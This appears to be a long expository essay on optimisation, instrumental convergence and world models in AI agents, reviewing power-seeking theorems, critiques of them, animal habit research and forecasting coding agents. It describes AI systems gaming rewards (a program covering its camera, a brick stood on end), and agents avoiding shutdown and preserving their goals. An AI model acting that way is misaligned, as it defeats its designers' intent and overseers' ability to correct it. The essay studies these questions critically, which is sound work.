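Suppose the grower can run the sprinklers on water from three sources. Draining the village well or the pipe that feeds it leaves the village dry by morning. Using the grower's own pond harms nobody but saves less fruit:

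| Source of water | Average value of the crop | Average if a dry village counts as a loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Village well | **80** | 70 |
| Pipe that feeds the well | 79 | 69 |
| Own pond | 75 | **75** |

A grower who counts only the crop will drain the well if doing so scores 5 points higher than the alternative, because the means matter only through their effect on the score. Maximising can also stop an agent from using drastic means. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It doesn't hoard resources or invent new technology, because either would delay the milk.

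If the village bans taking water from the well, the grower drains the pipe instead. Arbital calls this the nearest unblocked strategy. Similar plans tend to have similar forecasts, so when a ban removes the best plan, the next best is often a slight variation with the same drawback. Counting it as a loss when the village runs dry works better here, because that lowers the score of every plan that causes the harm, including plans nobody thought to ban.

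The best plan may also be one that the designer never considered. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes two such cases from earlier work. A program rewarded for minimising the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top, so it stood the red brick on end. Both programs may have found these solutions without forecasting anything, because training favours whatever scores well, but an agent that searched for the highest-scoring plan could find them too.

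### Instrumental goals

Some means are useful for many different ends. Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that we can therefore predict some of what a very capable agent will do without knowing what it ultimately wants. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π and one that wants paperclips would both do better if they kept running, kept their present goals, improved their own reasoning and technology, and acquired resources. This claim is known as the instrumental convergence thesis. Later writers often group most of these means together as "power".

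In a toy case, one action leads to a single final outcome, and another leads to a junction where the agent can choose among three other outcomes. If we draw the four utilities independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies past the junction with probability 3/4. An agent that knows its own utilities will therefore go to the junction three times out of four, although we know nothing about what it wants. With n outcomes past the junction, the probability is n/(n + 1).

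Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agents move among a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. They define what is true of "most" reward functions by taking any reward function and considering every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. In the toy case, there are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the outcomes, and the reward of 4 lies past the junction in 18 of them.

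The proof relies on symmetry. If the single outcome is best under one reward function, swapping its reward with that of an outcome past the junction produces a reward function under which the junction is best. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so the junction is best under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the single outcome. The same reasoning applies whenever one action's possible futures contain a relabelled copy of another's, provided the agent can't reach those futures in some other way.

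Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where the average is over reward functions, γ is the discount factor, V*(s) is the value of acting optimally from s, and R(s) is the reward for being there now. This measures how well the agent could do from s, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, and the toy junction has a power of 3/4.

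Once an agent is switched off, it usually can't leave that state. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent maximises its average reward over an endless future and could stay in at least two other states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid any one state it can't leave. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other futures available. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even if they are unrelated to the game's score.

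An action that leads to a state with more power can be less likely to be optimal. In one of their examples with uniform rewards, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, because for most reward functions the more powerful state is a detour.

### What the argument assumes about utilities

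The toy case doesn't need independent utilities. The answer is still 3/4 if the distribution treats all four outcomes alike and rules out ties. But other assumptions matter a great deal. Here are some changes to the case, with utilities uniform between 0 and 1 and independent unless the table states otherwise:

| Change | Probability that the junction is better |
|---|---|
| None | 3/4 |
| Reaching the junction costs 0.25 | about 1/2 |
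| Chance picks the outcome at the junction | 1/2 |
| The three outcomes past the junction always have equal utility | 1/2 |
| The other action leads to a choice among nine outcomes | 1/4 |

Gallow argues that an agent won't necessarily try to get something just because it would be useful, since getting it may have drawbacks. A billion dollars would help him achieve many of his ends, but he isn't likely to pursue it, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Defenders might reply that a superintelligent agent would find few drawbacks to acquiring resources. But a drawback is whatever the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which the argument was supposed to leave open.

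Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random and works out what the agent would do. In a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more actions, it is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. For example, suppose the agent can choose either of two certain outcomes or a coin toss between two others. If the four outcomes' utilities are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the coin toss is best about 30% of the time and each certain outcome about 35%.

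Gallow finds that when one choice leads to another, an agent with random desires is biased towards keeping its options open. If it can take a prize today or wait for one of 99 later prizes, it will almost always wait. This bias can also lead an agent to risk its survival. Suppose it can end a game safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again whenever it survives. Because playing can lead to more choices, an agent that chooses a plan and sticks to it is much more likely to play than to end the game safely.

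He accepts one item on Bostrom's list, that agents tend to preserve their desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that would make it choose a. It may also care whether its desires change, so there are three possible results: a with its old desires, b with its old desires, and a with new ones. If their utilities are independent draws from one distribution, keeping its desires is better with probability 2/3.

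*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has that goal to fail. This argument concerns what counts as irrational. An agent that ranks its options by its present utilities will still forecast that a different goal would lead it to choose worse outcomes by those utilities, so it will usually keep its current goal.

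### How to count outcomes

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) challenges the counting by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, most rearrangements of rewards favour entering it, just as most favour a choice among nine outcomes over the junction in the table.

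We could object that an agent would probably value all these states about equally, but then the argument depends on what agents are likely to value, not just on counting states. If we instead accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, Thorstad points out that people could make an agent harmless by telling it about Dreamland.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power in a way that can avoid counting. An agent has more power in one situation than in another if it can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could in the other, and others too. For example, if the junction also offered the single outcome, an agent with random utilities would strictly prefer the junction three quarters of the time and be indifferent otherwise. If it broke ties by flipping a coin, it would go to the junction with probability 7/8. This suggests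 an answer to Dreamland, because an agent that could count sheep outside anyway gives up nothing by staying there.

The preference becomes certain if the extra power helps with every goal. Suppose there are three outcomes, and limited resources force the agent to give each a probability of at least 0.2. It can give its favourite a probability of at most 0.6. If more resources lowered that minimum to 0.1, it could give its favourite up to 0.8. Every agent that isn't indifferent among all three outcomes would prefer to have the extra resources.

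Gallow considers similar definitions of power uninteresting, because an extra ability is never a disadvantage if the agent gives up nothing to get it. Tarsney replies that his result also implies that an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful situation will accept a small enough risk to reach it. But he concedes that real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so his definition often can't rank them. He also proves that no notion of power that predicts the choices of random agents can rank every pair of situations. He thinks such predictions are more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power.

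### From random utilities to real agents

Nobody builds agents by drawing utilities at random. Thorstad imagines someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the true moral values of these acts favour something other than helping, but that gives us no reason to expect a fairly decent person to harm her. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good reward functions and that some rearrangements are more likely than others in practice. They answer that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, though their theorem doesn't show how hard.

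An agent that wants more power may still pass it up when getting it would do too much harm. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that a state can seek power without destroying every rival, because it may care at least modestly about people elsewhere. In the grower's case, the loss of 10 assigned to the dry village outweighed a gain of 5 but would not have outweighed a gain of 50. The argument for catastrophe therefore requires agents that give people too little weight compared with what they could gain. Thorstad thinks its defenders have not shown that people will build such agents.

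Part of Thorstad's case concerns Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model, to suppose it was such a system, and it rejected the plan on moral grounds. A system's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do when carrying out a plan, but GPT-4o's answer does count against assuming that a capable system must take its instructions literally.

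Tarsney describes how the argument is meant to apply to real agents. If most possible goals favour seeking power, and it is hard to give an agent the right goals, then developers can't be very confident that training has removed the tendency to seek power before they deploy a capable agent. He doesn't defend this whole argument, and he thinks it is unclear whether giving agents the right goals will be hard. He aims only to partly support the premise that power is useful for most goals.

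### When everything maximises something

All these predictions assume that the agent maximises something in particular. Any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories, as we saw with Shah's twitching robot. Gallow proves a similar result about single choices. If the description of an outcome includes which action the agent took, infinitely many sets of desires make any given available action the uniquely best choice. We then couldn't predict what an agent will do from knowing only that it is an optimiser.

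We can give the word more content by looking at how a system produces its behaviour. Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of process that people call optimisation. A selection process can evaluate many candidates and keep a good one, as when a program tests thousands of circuit designs. A control process acts on the one world it is in and can't go back to try something else, as when a thermostat regulates a room.

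A system can combine selection and control. The grower compares several actions on paper, which is selection, and then has one night to protect the crop, which is control. We can test whether an agent selects, for instance by looking for the candidates and scores inside its program. The twitching robot fails this test if its program runs through a fixed list of movements, even though we can invent a utility function that those movements maximise.

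Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system in a way that doesn't require looking inside the agent. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from a much larger set of starting points, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. The system includes the surroundings as well as the agent. A grower, an orchard and a water supply form an optimising system if most of the crop survives from many different starting conditions and after many kinds of mishap, such as a blocked pipe or a broken pump. The twitching robot does not qualify if a push in the middle of its routine leaves it somewhere else.

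Flint's definition rules out a great deal, but it includes a ball that settles at the bottom of a bowl, which has no options to compare. We therefore can't infer that a system will find unforeseen solutions or seek power just because it meets the definition. To predict those behaviours, we also need to know how many kinds of obstacle the system can overcome. A thermostat that switches on the sprinklers in cold weather copes with changes in temperature but not with a dry pond, whereas the grower can look for another source of water. This ability makes it hard to stop the grower by banning use of the well.

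A trained program may also pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. Thorstad describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys and came to value the keys too. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent maximising the number of open chests would have stopped collecting keys once it had enough. Thorstad therefore distinguishes the reward function used in training from any function the trained system itself optimises. The power-seeking theorems apply directly only if we know that the system acts optimally for some reward function, which need not be the one used in training.

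### Proposals to avoid consequentialist reasoning

If these problems come from choosing actions by their consequences, developers could try to build systems that don't choose this way. Satisficing and quantilisation keep the forecasts but weaken the search for the best action. Other proposals restrict what the system does.

One approach is to build an oracle, a system that only answers questions. Arbital replies that many proposals for using oracles involve asking them for plans, which people then carry out. If the grower asks for the probability of frost, the grower still chooses what to do. If the grower instead asks which plan would save the most fruit, the oracle has to search through plans and rank them, and it may recommend draining the well. The grower can still refuse, but only after noticing what the plan would do to the village. The protection an oracle gives therefore depends on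 what people ask it and how well they can check its answers.

Another proposal is to have the agent imitate a person. Imitation can still be useful although, as Arbital points out, an accurate copy of a planner must represent planning. An accurate copy of a considerate grower would leave the well alone for the same reasons the grower does. But it would be no better at saving crops than the grower, and people who want better results will be tempted to pick whichever of its plans has the best forecast results, which brings back the maximising.

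A designer can also forbid certain acts or penalise them. Thorstad suggests estimating the probability g that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiplying the act's utility by g. If g is 0.5 for draining the well and 1 for using the pond, their scores become 40 and 75, so the grower uses the pond. But if the estimator wrongly assigns 0.99 to draining the pipe, which has the same effect as draining the well, that plan scores 78.2 and the grower chooses it.

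The method also depends on where we put zero, which makes no difference to ordinary expected utility. If the grower measures losses from a full crop instead, draining the well has a utility of −20 and using the pond −25. Multiplying by g gives −10 and −25, so the penalty now favours the well. Thorstad's alternative, which ignores every act whose g is below some threshold, avoids this problem but still needs an estimator that detects the pipe.

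He also mentions putting an upper limit on the agent's utility, which would make extreme gains less tempting. A limit alone doesn't remove the preference for power, since Tarsney's agents all have limited utilities and still prefer any situation that would help with every goal. But a limit can reduce the harm an agent will accept in exchange for power, if the agent gives that harm enough weight.

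More broadly, Arbital warns that planning may reappear inside a system even if nobody puts it there. Natural selection doesn't plan, but it favoured reproduction so strongly that it eventually produced people, who do. Similarly, Demski and Garrabrant argue that in any search through a space rich enough to contain agents, the highest-scoring result may itself be an optimiser whose aim only partly matches that of the search. For example, an agent trying to save the world might create a second agent to raise money for the effort, and the second might propose plans that raise more money by destroying the world.

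A system might also need to choose its own thoughts by their expected results in order to reason well enough to be useful. Arbital concludes that attempts to remove consequentialist reasoning may face a trade-off between safety and usefulness, without claiming that they must fail. The comparison with natural selection supports the possibility that optimisation can produce a system that plans, but it gives no estimate of how much optimisation that takes. A system that only forecasts frost may never come close to that amount.

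## Whether competent agents need explicit forecasts

Forecasting takes time, and an agent that trusts bad forecasts can choose badly. An agent can instead react directly to what it observes. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks defended this approach, arguing that the world is its own best model. He held that an agent that keeps sensing and acting can behave intelligently without representing its surroundings internally. For example, a robot that turns whenever it touches a wall can often get out of a room without a map.

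Others think an agent needs an internal model to cope with tasks it hasn't practised. Researchers call an agent model-based if it chooses actions by predicting their results, and model-free if it learns what to do without learning to make such predictions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, note that model-free programs now handle a wide range of tasks, as Brooks would have expected, but that some of them seem to have learned models of the world anyway. They prove that any agent that can achieve enough different goals has learned such a model, because its choices must contain the information needed to predict its environment.

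### What an agent's choices reveal

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many situations and at least two actions. The agent can always see which situation it is in and can get from any situation to any other, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest list. An agent has a failure rate of at most d on goals up to depth n if its chance of achieving each of them is at least 1 − d times the best possible chance. With d = 0.1, an agent must achieve a goal at least 72% of the time if the best agent would achieve it 80% of the time. The theorem's only assumption about how the agent works or learned is that it never chooses at random.

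The proof uses goals that the agent can achieve in either of two ways. Suppose a pump starts with probability P = 0.7 each time someone tries it, and we want to find P by watching an agent. We tell the agent to press a green button or a red one, and then to try the pump 10 times. If it presses green, it succeeds when the pump starts at most k times. If it presses red, it succeeds when the pump starts more than k times. We then vary k:

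| k | Chance of success with green | Chance of success with red | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Green |

The best agent switches from red to green at k = 7, so P is close to 7/10. An imperfect agent often switches at the same point. At k = 7, pressing red gives only 62% of the best possible chance, so an agent with a failure rate below 0.38 can't press it. The grower's bets on frost or a red ball also revealed a probability, but only the one the grower believed. The agent's switch reveals something close to the true probability, because the theorem assumes that the agent actually succeeds.

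An observer can repeat this for every situation and action. If P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d))].

With P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at a depth of 51 and 0.053 at a depth of 201. A depth of 51 allows 25 attempts, because the first button press is one sub-goal and each attempt takes two more. In 25 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the agent's imperfection raises this to 0.105. The bound therefore shrinks like sampling error, so halving it takes about four times the depth. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would reveal P to within 0.053, but only if it maintained that rate on goals with 1,801 sub-goals.

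The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a pump bursts once in every 1,000 starts, the error bound at a depth of 201 and d = 0.1 is about 0.003. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions while treating a burst as impossible, or as four times as likely as it is.

If an agent's goals concern only the next step, its choices may reveal nothing about any single probability. Suppose the grower always uses whichever of two pumps is more likely to start. The choice is the same whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even an agent that is optimal for every immediate goal needn't reveal any of the probabilities, so it can act optimally without having learned them. We could narrow the probability of frost to between 0.2 and 0.6 from the grower's choice to run the sprinklers, but only because we knew how much money each outcome was worth.

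Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents that didn't meet the theorem's conditions. They trained these agents on records of random behaviour in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

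*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. For randomised agents in a fully observed environment, the failure rate has to be below 1/2. An agent that tossed a coin to choose a button would succeed half the time for every k, which is at least half of the best possible chance, and its choices would reveal nothing about the pump. When the failure rate is below 1/2, an observer can estimate P from which button the agent presses more often, though less precisely. With P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.19 at a depth of 51 and 0.08 at a depth of 201. Cifuentes also shows that the agent can be much less general than the original theorem assumes. Success at goals that combine only two lists of sub-goals is enough,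 and the number of these grows much more slowly with depth than the total number of goals, which grows doubly exponentially.

### Whether the agent uses the model

An agent could choose the right buttons by looking them up in a short table that lists "red" for every k up to 6 and "green" for every higher k. The table encodes a probability of about 0.7, but an agent that looks up its answers makes no predictions. Richens and colleagues accept this point. Their theorem shows that a policy encodes a model, but does not show whether the agent plans with it. A table that covered every goal would soon be too large for any memory, so a general agent of realistic size has to compute its answers, possibly without simulating what would happen. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, similarly notes that an agent can learn a policy without explicitly modelling the world,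 although we can view its policy as implicitly containing a model.

An earlier result of this kind, the good regulator theorem, was stated too broadly. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, their proof establishes only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller's policy is deterministic. A policy that takes the same action in every situation is also deterministic, so the neighbour who runs the sprinklers every spring night would count as having a model of the weather.

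Researchers can look for better evidence inside a program. For instance, they can train a second program to read the positions of the pieces in a board game from the activity of a neural network that plays it. They then alter that activity to represent a different position and check whether the network chooses a move that suits the altered board. If it does, the representation affects its choices. However, it may be unclear how much of the board representation was in the network and how much the second program added. A network can also represent the current position without predicting the next one.

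### Habits and goals in animals

Psychologists use a behavioural test to find out whether an animal acts on what it knows about consequences. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the outcome-devaluation test, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed with rats. It has three stages:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
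2. Away from the lever, the researchers make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing.

The last stage has to be unrewarded because the rat could otherwise learn from receiving unwanted food that pressing is no longer worthwhile. To press less without that feedback, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that it no longer wants them. After the devaluation, moderately trained rats press less, which psychologists call goal-directed behaviour, while extensively trained rats keep pressing, which they call a habit.

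A rat that has just eaten might respond less because it is full or sleepy. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes a test that accounts for this. Each rat learns two actions, one that earns grain pellets and one that earns sugar. It then gets free access to one of the foods for an hour, followed by ten minutes in which it can perform either action but neither is rewarded. The researchers later repeat the test with the other food. A full or sleepy rat would do less of both actions, while a goal-directed rat would mainly do less of the one that had earned the food it just ate.

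*The value of foresight (2011)* links habits to model-free learning, in which the agent stores a value for each action and retrieves it later. It links goal-directed control to model-based learning, in which the agent stores what each action leads to and works out the value when it chooses. Devaluing the food immediately changes the value the agent works out, but leaves the stored value as it was. Habits tend to take over in simple environments after plenty of experience, while goal-directed control is more common in new or changing ones.

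Forecasts can also cover what the agent will want later. Someone who orders pie at the start of dinner may judge it by their present hunger and then be full when it arrives. People also buy food when they aren't hungry, because they expect to be hungry later. *The value of foresight* models such choices by having the agent predict its own hunger and thirst as well as its surroundings.

A rat can pass a devaluation test by knowing what one action brings and whether it still wants that, without imagining a sequence of events. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, actions in many devaluation studies did not become habitual even after extensive training.

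### The search for habits in people

Researchers have had even more trouble producing habits in people. In one of five experiments by de Wit and colleagues, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group had 6 training trials and the other had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, so pressing the pedal for that wrist served no purpose. Longer training did not make the students more likely to keep pressing it. Longer training had no effect in the other four experiments either.

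Two of those experiments tried to repeat a 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, in which 31 people pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack. After eating one of the snacks until they were full, people with one day of training pressed less for it, while people with three days did not. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, count three later studies that failed to reproduce this difference. In two of them, most participants did not adjust their responses after either amount of training. The researchers took this as evidence that people can form habits in a single day.

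Vázquez-Millán and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. Participants didn't have to eat the snacks they earned during the test, so some may have kept pressing to get snacks for later. The test would classify this planning as habit. To reduce this problem, the researchers paid 107 students in money and then changed one of the outcomes so that it lost them money. Three days of training again had no more effect than one, and far fewer participants behaved as if from habit. Those who did were more likely to have misunderstood the change. In a new analysis of data from the two earlier studies, people were also more likely to keep responding if the devaluation had worked poorly on them. These people may have failed to adjust for a reason other than habit, like the forecaster who hadn't heard about the frost-proof crop.

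Another version of the test changes what an action does instead of what its outcome is worth. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three experiments in which pressing a key at first made a reward more likely and later less likely. People with three days of training reduced their key pressing as much as those with less training.

People may form habits but override them when they have time to think. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* reports that, under time pressure, people were slower to switch away from responses they had practised more. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* also presents a task that, according to its title, produces habits in people. So the failed experiments show that people can usually still use what they know about consequences after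 a few days of practice, but they don't show that people lack habits.

### Predicting the choice instead of the outcome

A program can also learn which option is better without predicting what either one leads to. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach in AI systems that write machine-learning programs. These systems write many candidates, run them and keep the best, but a single run can take hours. To save time, some use a language model to predict how two candidates would perform, then run only the one predicted to perform better.

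Lee and colleagues prove that predicting how programs will run can't improve on the best decision the available information supports. Suppose that, given the text of two programs and a task description, the first has a 60% chance of winning. A selector that imagines both runs and then picks the first with probability π is right with probability 0.6π + 0.4(1 − π), which is at most 0.6. The imagined runs depend only on information the selector already had, so they add no evidence about how the real runs will turn out. Similarly, simulating tonight's weather from a thermometer reading adds no evidence about frost, while reading a second thermometer does.

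This proof compares decision rules that use the same information, and does not limit their computation. Two numbers determine their product, but most people still have to work out 6,288 × 1,048. Similarly, imagining an outcome may help an agent with limited computing power work out what its information implies. Lee and colleagues leave it to experiments to determine which method comes closer to the ideal decision.

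Predicting outcomes can also make a choice worse, because a model can be accurate about the wrong things. In an example from Lee and colleagues, running a program produces one digit that shows success and ten that have nothing to do with success. Each digit is either 0 or 1:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the success digit is 1 | 80% | 30% |
| Chance that each other digit is 1 | 10% | 90% |
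| Average over all eleven digits | 16% | 85% |

Suppose a world model can use only one rate for all of a program's digits, and developers train it to make the observed output as likely as possible. It will learn the averages in the last row and always choose program B, although program A succeeds far more often. If they trained the same model only on the success digit, it would choose A every time. The model fails because it is too simple to give the success digit its own rate, but real logs pose a similar problem, since they contain far more text about progress than about the score. Errors can also compound when a model simulates a run in several stages, as they can in any long plan.

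To test direct selection, Lee and colleagues trained a model called ForeCritic on 5,000 pairs of programs, each labelled with the one that scored higher when run. On 12,438 other pairs, it picked the better program 79.4% of the time, up from 54.5% before this training. General-purpose language models were right 53% to 62% of the time, but the two highest of these figures come from an earlier paper that used a larger set of pairs. ForeCritic also replaced most of the runs in two program-writing systems, and in a third it replaced the language-model judge. The systems finished 4.4 to 7.5 times faster, and their average scores stayed within 0.01 of the original or rose. Each system attempted each of the ten tasks only once, so small differences in score mean little.

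All 26 tasks in the main test also appeared in training, and many of the programs did too. On the 501 pairs in which both programs were new, accuracy fell to 71.5%. In a test of 91 pairs from another source, ForeCritic's lead over a general-purpose model was too small to rule out chance.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of skipping the prediction, because ForeCritic learned from 5,000 real results and the general-purpose models had no such training. A fairer test would use the same results to train one model to predict outcomes and another to choose directly. Lee and colleagues say they would have liked to make this comparison of training methods.

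ForeCritic chooses between programs written by another system, and it always applies the measure it learned in training. If the user starts to care about speed or memory as well as the test score, ForeCritic will keep choosing by the old measure until someone retrains it, like a rat that keeps pressing for food it no longer wants. A model that predicted each program's score, speed and memory use could apply the new criterion at once. These limits also explain why the proof is compatible with the theorem about general agents, which covers agents that pursue many goals over many steps.

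Even with one fixed measure, the program more likely to win can have the lower average score. In another example from Lee and colleagues, one program always scores 0.6, while another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. The second program wins more often, but its average is about 0.31. ForeCritic estimates which program is more likely to win, so an accurate estimate would favour the second. Lee and colleagues also define a version that estimates average scores, which would avoid this mistake, but they haven't tested it.

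### Language models that forecast before acting

*ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trained coding agents to state a forecast before every action. The agent summarises the state of the code, predicts whether its next check will pass, and either commits to the forecast or abstains. It then acts, and the result shows whether the forecast was right.

The training rewards the agent for committing to a correct forecast and penalises it for committing to a wrong one. The size of the penalty depends on how reliable the developers want the forecasts to be. If they set the target at 75%, the penalty for a wrong forecast is three times the reward for a correct one, so committing has a positive average reward only when the forecast is more than 75% likely to be right.

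On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the largest agent that used forecasts solved 57.2%. An agent with matching training but no forecasts solved 51.0%, and one that kept a written memory of past steps solved 52.4%. During training, the share of correct forecasts rose from 44% to 69%. A version that kept the forecasts but did not use them to give credit to individual steps solved 54.2%, so about half of the improvement at this size came from the way the training rewarded each step.

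Ge and colleagues also had the agent use its forecasts to choose actions. Whenever it abstained or predicted failure, it wrote three alternatives and took the one with the best forecast. This raised the success rate by 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on model size. The largest model gained 0.6 points, less than the normal variation between runs.

They prove that better forecasts limit the loss from choosing this way. If D(k) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities for action k and the forecast ones, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and scores lie between 0 and U, then the average loss from taking action a instead of the best action b is at most

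U × [√(D(a)/2) + √(D(b)/2)].

If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the divergence is 0.02 for both actions, the limit is 0.2. A divergence of 0.02 can change an action's estimated value by at most 0.1, so this limit has the same form as the earlier limit of 2e, with e = 0.1.

These results don't contradict Lee and colleagues' proof. Making a forecast gives the agent no new evidence, but acting and then seeing whether the forecast was right gives it evidence to learn from. Most of the benefit in Ge and colleagues' tests appeared during training, and using forecasts to choose among actions added less.

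Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, gave forecasts more influence over the choice of action without retraining the models. At each step, their agent proposes up to eight actions and predicts what it would observe after each one. A language model then gives each predicted result a score C from 0 to 100, where lower is better, and the action receives a weight proportional to exp(−C/10). Between two actions with scores of 10 and 40, the first gets about 95% of the weight. The agent considers these weights when making its final choice, then repeats the process from what it observes next. It also uses a memory of earlier steps to improve its proposals and predictions.

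On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, Lu and colleagues' agent, built on the model Gemma, completed 65.7% of tasks in a single attempt. ReAct, a method that reasons about each observation and then proposes one action, completed 20.1%. But Lu and colleagues' agent completed 60.4% when it could propose only one action at each step, so comparing imagined alternatives explains little of the difference. Without its memory, the agent completed 56.7%. The agent still made predictions in both tests, so they don't show how well it would have done without any.

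The advantage also depended on the task and the model. With Qwen3.5-9B on ScienceWorld, a set of simple science tasks, the forecasting agent completed 32.2% and ReAct completed 34.4%. WorldEvolver, another method that predicts observations, did worse than ReAct on ALFWorld with two of the three models.

Forecasting was also slower, averaging 6.72 seconds per step compared with 0.51 for ReAct. But the extra time doesn't seem to explain the large difference on ALFWorld, because even with five attempts at each task, ReAct completed only 24.6% of them at least once.
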